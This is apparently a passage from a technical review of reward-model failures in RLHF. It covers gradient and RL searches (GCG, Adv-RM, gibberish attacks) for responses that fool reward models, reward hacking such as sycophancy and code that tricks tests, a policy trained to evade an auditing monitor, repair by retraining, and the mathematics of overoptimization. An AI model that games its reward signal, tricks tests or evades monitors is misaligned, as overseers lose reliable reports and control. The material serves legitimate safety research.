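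Researchers could estimate how reliable a search is by testing it on strings short enough to check. At 10,000 scores a second, a computer can score every two-token string made from 10,000 common tokens in less than three hours. Comparing GCG's results with the highest score would show how often it finds the true maximum. Researchers could also check whether any single swap improves a three-token result, since scoring all 768,000 swaps takes about 77 seconds. Neither test guarantees that the search works equally well on strings of 100 tokens.

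### Searching for fluent strings

A search that looks only at the score will nearly always end in gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for text that a language model finds unlikely. For a string t of n tokens, they maximize

f(t) + (λ/n) log p(t),

where f is the quantity of interest, p is the probability that the language model gives the string, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They search with several values of λ at once because the best value varies. In one experiment, they looked for text after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog". The most effective string was mostly broken code. A more natural one beginning "canine not running" was somewhat less effective but about 90 times less surprising to the model, as measured by perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token.

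This penalty is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. Let f(t) be the reward for a response t, p(t) its probability under the policy's starting model, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Under the best KL-penalized policy, the log probability of t, multiplied by β, is f(t) + β log p(t) plus a constant. With β = λ/n, the fluent search therefore looks for that policy's most likely n-token response. This response could still be rare, since the policy spreads its probability over many others, but it's much more relevant to training than the highest-scoring gibberish.

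Suppose the starting policy gives each token of some odd string a probability of 1 in 1,000. With β at 0.1, a policy that always wrote the string would lose 0.69 points of reward per token. Adding two such tokens to "LOVE" would raise the score by 4.9 and the penalty by about 1.4, for a net gain of about 3.5. But a 20-token string would have a penalty of 13.8, more than the 9.68 that the best long string scored. The policy would then do better with ordinary answers as long as they scored above about −4.

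### Synthetic images in vision research

Researchers had used a similar technique on image networks for years. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the activation of one unit in GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. Pixels can change by small amounts, so the technique doesn't need token swaps.

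The argument for this method is that it can separate causes from things that merely occur with them. If a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether it detects dogs or grass, but an image built from scratch might show which.

Without further constraints, however, the method produced noisy patterns that strongly activated the unit but looked like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues got recognizable pictures through regularization, adding constraints that favor natural-looking images. For example, they randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. They warned that a single extreme image can still mislead. One unit's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but further images and photographs showed that the unit responded mainly to fur-like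 texture, even on a spoon.

Researchers still use the method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied it to directions in a network's internal activity that represent concepts such as cars and cats. The paper found that the synthetic images were consistent with the photographs that most strongly activated the same directions.

### Do the images help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict a network's behavior. Participants saw images that activated part of the network very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthetic reference images, ten participants were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs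 as references, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% versus 91%. With only one reference image, the figures fell to about 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than non-experts. The test may favor photographs because the images to be judged were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks handle natural images.

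Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthetic images were misleading. They added a small circuit with a classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images 99.49% of the time. For photographs, the circuit passed on a unit's normal activation. For synthetic images, it passed on something unrelated, so the method could produce a picture of the Mona Lisa for any unit. The network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical images without changing that network's accuracy.

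They also tested an unmodified network. In about the first two-thirds of its layers, the activity produced by photographs of a class was no closer to the activity produced by the class's synthetic image than to the activity produced by photographs from other classes. Finally, they proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points is not enough to predict its other values. For any neural network unit, another possible unit has the same extremes but differs so much elsewhere that a prediction based on the extremes can be wrong by at least half the range, which is no better in the worst case than always guessing the midpoint.

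In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) build images that produce the same distribution of activity inside the network as real photographs do, instead of maximizing activation. This gave clearer pictures in their tests. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that manipulates both the synthetic images and the photographs that activate a unit most, so relying on natural examples doesn't solve tampering.

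### Which objections apply to reward models

Developers train policies to produce whatever a reward model scores highest, so they may need to find the kind of strange inputs that vision researchers try to remove. For an image network, noisy patterns are only a nuisance, because nobody will train a camera to produce them. Building strings that resemble ordinary responses, much as VITAL builds images that resemble ordinary ones, would hide some of the reward model's flaws.

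The finding that synthetic and natural images produce different internal activity also matters less here, because a policy gets the same reward for a high-scoring string regardless of how the network computed the score.

The mathematical result applies in full, so a developer who knows that "** LIFE." scores 9.45 can infer almost nothing about how the reward model ranks two paragraphs about tax. Borowski and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers could easily repeat it with text by showing people either GCG strings or high-scoring ordinary responses and asking them to predict which of two new responses scores higher. I expect people would predict better after seeing ordinary responses here too, but the experiment would measure how well they understand the reward model's normal behavior, not how well they can anticipate reward hacking.

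The fooling circuit is the most worrying precedent. A reward model that detected gibberish and gave it low scores would look safe in a GCG search, but it could still overrate fluent answers that contain confident mistakes. A developer might create such a model unintentionally by collecting GCG strings and training the reward model to reject them.

GCG uses the gradient of the score with respect to the tokens, while a policy in reinforcement learning gets only the scores of responses it has already generated. The policy can reach a very unlikely string only gradually, and only if the responses along the way also score better than its usual ones. The two searches can therefore end at different strings even with the same reward model.

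### Earlier tests of learned rewards

Before GCG existed, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used gradients in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to see which parts of an input affected a learned reward. They then guessed what rule the network had learned and tested the guess with inputs they made by hand. They didn't search for an input that maximized the reward.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The gradient showed that the network mostly ignored the image from before the move, although the correct rule required it. The researchers guessed that the network predicted a reward whenever no goal block was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. Their handmade images supported this. When they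 removed the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 even though the agent had reached the first goal.

This flaw did little harm in training. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the grid with two goals. Reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, although both scores had shifted. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the learned reward would encourage the agent to go to it.

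The researchers found something similar in two Atari video games. The learned reward depended mostly on the ball's position in Breakout, which makes sense, but mostly on the score display in Seaquest. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. The equivalent figure for Breakout without the display was only 35%, although its reward looked more sensible. How reasonable a reward looks is evidently a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will do.

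Michaud and colleagues explain that standard interpretability methods treat all changes in a network's output as equally important. But multiplying every reward by a large positive number changes the output a lot without changing the best policy, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can completely change the best policy.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, knew of no other earlier attempt to interpret deep learned reward functions. Their method compares part of the path an agent took with an alternative from the same starting point and shows the average reward for each. Among other criteria, it favors alternatives that a policy trained on the reward would be likely to take. In tests using a simulated burning building, a second network trained on these comparisons got better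 at predicting the rewards of new paths, but its predictions were far from perfect.

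## Training a language model to find high-scoring bad responses

GCG builds one string at a time and needs the reward model's weights. Researchers can instead train a language model to write high-scoring responses, using only the reward model's scores as feedback. The trained model can then attack the reward model on new prompts without a new search.

Ordinary RLHF also trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, and a rising score may just mean better answers. A search for the reward model's errors therefore needs a second signal that a response is bad. Researchers have obtained this signal by using a second reward model, restricting the search to meaningless text, using a policy that had learned to give bad answers, or comparing responses with a reference solution.

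### How Adv-RM works

Bukharin and colleagues call their method Adv-RM. They start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use reinforcement learning to train it against two reward models at once. For a prompt x and a response y, its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − 25 otherwise.

R₁ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the second reward model. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. The examples below apply the formula to three invented responses, with λ set to 10 and the threshold set to 0.

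| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 |
| Answer with gibberish in the middle | 0.8 | −2.0 | 20.8 |
| Answer that both models score low | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26.0 |

Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because both models might give a response a high score and differ only in how high. With λ at 1, a response that scores 5 and 3 would get the same reward as one that scores 1 and −1. With λ at 10, the first gets −25 and the second gets 11. Without the threshold, a large λ would reward terrible responses that both models score low.

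The researchers then keep a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If the values for the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of them would pass the second test.

The final check uses a gold reward that played no part in the search. In the synthetic experiments, this was the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The researchers used it to relabel a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack succeeds by the standard criterion if the target scores the response above another response to the same prompt but the gold reward scores it lower. The strict criterion requires the target to score the response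 above the target's average and the gold reward to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below the gold average.

### Comparison with ordinary overoptimization

For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on the target's score alone for 150 steps, three times as many as it took to reach the best gold reward. These are the success rates on 128 prompts.

| Method | Standard, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, training prompts | Strict, test prompts |
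|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Overoptimization | 8.3% | 7.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.6% | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |

The target therefore had a serious flaw for nearly every prompt, but ordinary training on the same target rarely led a policy to exploit one. Bukharin and colleagues report that the overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. By the strict criterion, it may have produced high-scoring bad responses no more often than chance. About 2.5% of the starting model's responses should fall as far below the gold average as the criterion requires. If the target's scores were unrelated to the gold reward, half of those, or 1.25% of all responses, would also score above the target's average. The overoptimized policy's strict rates have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points,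 so they are not clearly higher than 1.25%.

The results differ mainly because Adv-RM's reward increases as a response gets worse, as measured by the second model. Ordinary training has no such incentive. If good and bad responses both score well, it may settle on the good ones, especially when the starting policy already writes them. Adv-RM's success rate shows how easily a search can find bad responses that score highly, not how often RLHF produces them.

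The comparison also makes ordinary training look a little safer than it is, because Adv-RM generated four attacks per prompt and submitted the one with the largest weighted difference, and because 150 steps is a short run. The gap was smaller when the researchers attacked three public reward models and asked people to judge 50 responses per method.

| Target | Adv-RM | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
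| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Judging responses one at a time can also miss harm that comes from repetition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and a gold reward might well score it as high as any other. But a counselor who starts most replies this way sounds mechanical, and the policy's score on an outside counseling benchmark fell as its reward kept rising.

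The attacks on public models found different flaws in each. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, though there was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model.

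The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people counted 83% of the attacks as successful, while the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B counted 71% and 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may have fooled the language models as well. If so, a developer who relied on Llama 405B for the gold check would badly underestimate how often the attacks succeed.

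### When disagreement signals an error

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to responses like those in the data. On unfamiliar text, both extrapolate, and different random seeds can lead to different scores. A large difference therefore suggests that at least one model is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

Disagreement is a useful sign only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the adversarial policy. They conclude that developers can use disagreement to find attacks, but that subtracting it from the reward during normal training, as some earlier methods do, is unlikely to help much.

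The second correlation is hard to interpret because the paper uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂. If the researchers plotted the weighted difference, which varies mostly with the second model's score, a correlation of −0.70 would largely mean that the second model agrees with the gold reward.

More fundamentally, the method misses any bad response that both models score high, as the researchers acknowledge. Models trained on the same data will learn the same labeling mistakes. If labelers preferred confident answers even when those answers were wrong, two reward models trained with different random seeds would both overrate confidence. Models built on the same base model may also inherit the same biases. A second model with different training data and a different base would expose more errors, but it would also disagree with the target for legitimate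 reasons, such as its labelers having different tastes.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second reward model. The researchers altered the attacking model's output space so that it produced meaningless text, then trained it to maximize the score from the target reward model. Since none of this text answers the prompt, the target is wrong whenever it scores a response above a good answer.

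Their main target was the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. These are its mean scores on 100 prompts.

| Response | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after training | +43.78 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Gibberish before training | −18.15 |

All 800 of the trained model's responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26.3 points implies that about one labeler in 260 billion would prefer GPT-5's answer. A similar attack on a reward model built on Qwen reached a mean score of +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5.

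None of the random token strings scored higher than GPT-5's responses, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. High-scoring gibberish is rare enough that a developer testing random strings would almost certainly miss it, though optimization can find it.

Another version of the attack on the same model reached a mean score of +33.64, and its scores also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of the responses averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's responses, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged above +30. A search limited to short strings could have missed this flaw.

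A normal policy trained on this reward model would not necessarily start writing such text. The attacking model's altered output space contained only gibberish, so the model could improve gradually from −18.15 by moving from worse-scoring gibberish to better. A normal policy starts with readable answers that already score higher than most nonsense, so it is unlikely to have a similarly gradual route to high-scoring gibberish.

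Zhang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty. Suppose a normal starting policy gave every token of a 2,048-token string a 50% chance, which is a generous assumption. With β at 0.1, a policy that always wrote the string would incur a penalty of 142 points and gain only 26 points over GPT-5's answers. The gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.02. Even without the penalty, a policy would still have to find the strings.

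### Searching for errors in both directions

A reward model can also score good responses too low. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for both kinds of error. To find good responses with low scores, they start with a policy trained on human preferences, which should mostly write good answers. At each step, they take its five most likely next tokens and favor the one that lowers the reward model's score the most, with an adjustment for fluency. To find bad responses with high scores, they train another policy on the same preferences with the labels reversed and favor tokens that raise the score.

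The second signal here comes from the policy's training, and language models then check whether the responses are still good or bad as intended. For one request for help with a cyberattack, the search found a refusal with misspellings and erratic capital letters that scored −1.2, while two answers that offered advice on carrying out the attack scored 2.1 and 3.3. The refusal is badly written, but a reward model for safety should still score it higher. The example also shows a weakness in the method. The dataset labeled the answer that scored 3.3 as preferred, and a policy trained on such labels won't always write good responses.

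The search found low-scoring good responses more effectively than two baselines that didn't use the reward model to guide them. For high-scoring bad responses, the baselines also worked, and the search found fewer than it might have. Considering ten or more tokens at each step instead of five uncovered more failures but made the text less readable.

As in the million-response example, scoring a few good responses too low does much less harm than scoring a few bad ones too high. Scores that are too low do more harm if the reward model penalizes a whole category, such as refusals in informal English, because the policy may then stop producing responses of that kind.

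### Retraining on the failures

Once a search has found bad high-scoring responses, the obvious fix is to add them to the reward model's training data as rejected responses. Bukharin and colleagues pair each one with a response from the starting model that the target reward model scores above average. They don't pay anyone to label the pairs, because the attacks succeed so often that the adversarial response is nearly always worse. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

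The researchers report that RLHF with the repaired reward models could continue for three times as many steps without reward hacking, or two to three times as many in the experiments with real preference data. But the best gold reward during training was only slightly higher than with the original reward models. The repair mainly protects developers who can't tell when to stop training. Someone with a reliable gold measure could use the original reward model, stop when gold reward peaks, and get almost as good a policy with a third of the computation (224 GPU-hours instead of 672).

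Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the adversarial responses because they were too similar to each other.

After Pathmanathan and Huang enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and retrained the reward model from scratch, its accuracy on unmodified test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0%. With 512 test pairs, either drop could be noise. The retrained models were more robust when the researchers made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to odd capitalization. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the failures, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

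Ordinary tests may not show the benefit of such repairs. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out data than the original, but policies trained on it were better and stayed closer to their starting model.

### Does repair remove the flaw?

When an attack stops working after two rounds, the bad high-scoring responses may be gone. They may also still exist where the adversarial policy doesn't find them, or both reward models may now overrate them. RLHF training stayed stable for longer, which is good evidence that the repair did more than stop the adversarial policy from finding bad responses, because the RLHF policies had a different objective. But RLHF training eventually went wrong in some experiments by other groups.

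Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a policy called the Hacker to get high scores while avoiding detection by the Auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. They then either retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses or left it unchanged and used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricking the tests instead of solving the problem.

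| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| RLHF with the original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses prevented about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models had the same biases from their training data, so disagreement between the models couldn't reveal those biases. They describe retraining as a "one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around, in contrast to the Auditor's continuous monitoring. Their results don't establish this, because a repair that was incomplete from the start would produce the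 same numbers, and the Auditor doesn't change during RLHF either.

The experiment by Baldo and colleagues tests the idea more directly. Every five training steps, a language model read samples of the counseling policy's replies and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had at least one of these habits and the preferred reply had none. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained on it still improved on the outside benchmark at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising. The bad habits it developed were mostly different from the original ones.

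The repair seems to have worked on the habits it targeted, but the policy learned others. This may be partly because the researchers required every preferred response to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. If that model also overrated a habit nobody had listed, the habit would be more common among the preferred responses, and retraining would reinforce it. Adv-RM has a milder form of this weakness, since its preferred responses must score above average on the model being repaired. Having people choose the preferred responses would avoid this but would cost more.

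*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs the policy along with the reward model. A language model writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic, and supplies a harmful and a safe answer to each. The method checks whether the policy complies with the requests and whether the reward model overrates harmful answers. It repairs the reward model before training the policy on it, because training on the flawed version would make the policy give more harmful answers.

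A second round of attacks found failures 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%. This round used the same kinds of requests and the same judge, so the low figure doesn't extend to other attacks. Liang and colleagues say their method isn't designed for strings like those GCG finds. The policy also improved on outside tests such as HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. Some of this gain would have come from any safety data, since the same procedure with a large general dataset reached 88%.

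The attacker and the reward model can also be trained together. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to insert errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems while a process reward model learns to detect them. An automatic comparison with the reference solution determines whether a step is really wrong, so this check doesn't depend on another learned model. As the reward model improved, the generator moved from miscounting to subtler mistakes in logic. Other language models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate when guided by the resulting reward model than when guided by the best competing process reward model.

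The reward model still missed solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such errors, so the reward model had little chance to learn them. A larger generator also helped more than a larger reward model did. Both findings suggest that training against a generator improves the reward model only on roughly the kinds of errors the generator can produce. Wang and colleagues warn that when the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

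Researchers could learn more by attacking a repaired reward model with a method that wasn't used in the repair. For a model repaired with Adv-RM, natural choices would be GCG and the gibberish search, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a source of training examples. If those attacks also became less successful, the repair would have fixed more than the weaknesses Adv-RM finds. A developer who saw no change in their success would know that the failed Adv-RM attack was weak evidence about other inputs.

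## How far optimization moves a policy towards the maximum

Searches for the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs keep finding flaws, and theory suggests they always will. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about policies whose probabilities can vary continuously. By this theorem, the learned reward and the true reward rank at least two such policies in opposite orders, unless the learned reward ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. Whether a policy exploits a flaw therefore depends on how far and in which direction training moves it.

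### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the usual objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy is the tilted distribution that Christian and colleagues used to compare base models:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. To see why no policy does better, solve this equation for r(y), as DPO does, and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

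β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique best policy.

Suppose a starting policy has three possible responses, and the third is extremely rare but scores far above the others. The last three columns show the best policy's probabilities for different values of β.

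| Response | Starting probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 77% | 39% | almost 0% |
| Second | 0.1 | 2 | 23% | 32% | almost 0% |
| Third | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 0.007% | 29% | almost 100% |

As β falls from 1 to 0.25, the third response goes from rare to nearly the only one the best policy produces. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy rises from 0.07 to 5.0 and then to 18.4 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms).

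The best policy gives response A a higher probability than response B when A's reward exceeds B's by more than β times the natural log of the ratio of B's starting probability to A's. The third response scores 8 points higher than the second but starts out ten million times less likely. The natural log of ten million is 16.1, so the third becomes more likely than the second when β falls below 8/16.1, or about 0.5.

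### Why training can miss the best policy

If the third response's probability stayed at 10⁻⁸, a training run of 76,800 responses, as long as those of Lyu and colleagues, would have a 0.08% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the policy never generates, so with β at 0.25 the run would probably end near the best mixture of the other two responses, 14% for the first and 86% for the second, although the mathematical optimum almost always gives the third.

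Real policies don't set the probability of each response separately, so training on similar responses could make the third response more likely before it ever appears. For example, if adding one exclamation mark increases the reward, the policy may soon produce responses with five.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared trained policies with the best possible one. Their reward was the output of a classifier that predicted whether a product review was positive, and the policy was a small version of GPT-2 that continued passages from books. To estimate the best policy's reward, they sampled many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, but further training mostly closed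 the gap.

Like training, this estimate can't include a response that nobody sampled. For larger KL values, the researchers couldn't practically draw enough samples to make an estimate, though the trained policies' rewards kept rising.

They also trained policies on this reward without a KL penalty. One continued a passage about love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore reach gibberish even when it starts from a model that writes readable text. The 2019 language model and sentiment classifier used here aren't much like a current system, but the result is a good reason not to assume that only a deliberate attack can find such strings.

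### How far best-of-n can move

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but it also changes the distribution of responses. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the selected one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log of this density, which works out to

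log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Many papers treated this expression as the exact KL, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same, which fails when some responses are common. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time. The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is accurate when every response is so rare that n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with most long answers.

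Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, whatever its score. By the formula, reaching 5 nats takes an n of about 400, and best-of-400 would return the third response in the table at most 0.0004% of the time. The best KL-penalized policy at 5 nats returns it 29% of the time. So two policies with the same KL from the starting model can differ greatly in how often they produce a rare flaw.

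### Overoptimization curves

In summarization experiments, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) showed that quality can rise and then fall as a policy moves away from its starting model. Human labels were too expensive for measuring this in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had it label pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies using best-of-n and PPO.

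The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. If the formulas hold far enough, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL where it peaks for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

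Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher peaks in gold reward and slower declines, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL and had similar gaps between proxy and gold reward.

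Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and this drift adds to the KL. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold reward.

A KL penalty did not increase the gold reward that a policy earned at a given KL. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as ending training sooner would. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

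Independent noise in the proxy can make gains in the gold reward smaller than predicted, but it can't turn them into losses in the simple normal model that Wen and colleagues later tested. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Their experiment can't detect flaws that the proxy shares with the gold reward, and the two may well share some because both were GPT-3 models.

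### Recent measurements

More recent experiments show similar curves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards from written rubrics. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%, a modest loss. On science questions, the gold score fell further, dropping 22 points from its peak. Both gold tests used a different set of questions from training, so some of the decline may reflect poor transfer to new questions.

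*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a faster decline in a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a GRPO run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the final policy got 141 wrong that it had originally answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its original mistakes. Its answers also had more citations and legal jargon.

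The KL of 0.007 logged at step 45 is more likely an average per token than a total over whole responses, in which case a 300-token answer would have a KL of about 2 nats. If 0.007 were the total, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the share of correct answers to at most 6 percentage points. Sampling noise may also account for part of the early drop. The low figure is therefore probably not evidence that a policy can do great damage while barely moving. Anyone setting a KL limit needs to know whether the training software reports KL per token or per response.

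The most systematic recent study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward.

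This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

Their theory gives a reason for such slow growth. If gold rewards are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL of K can gain more than

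σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't increase the maximum gain. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 moves this point from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

The formula limits the gain but does not predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that a carefully constructed proxy retains a gain however large K becomes. Their experiments also provide little evidence about very rare flaws, because they didn't train any policies and only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. A flaw with a probability of one in 100 million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing among all these responses.

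### Other shapes and other methods

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model can make the true reward rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists three other possibilities: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that with best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once.

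Predicting how further optimization will affect true quality requires an assumption about how quality varies with the proxy score. Suppose the bottom half of responses by proxy score are bad, nearly all of the top half are good, the top 0.1% are bad, and the top ten-millionth are good again. Best-of-10 would usually return a good response, best-of-100,000 a bad one, and best-of-a-billion a good one. A developer therefore can't be sure that falling quality will keep falling or that rising quality has yet to peak.

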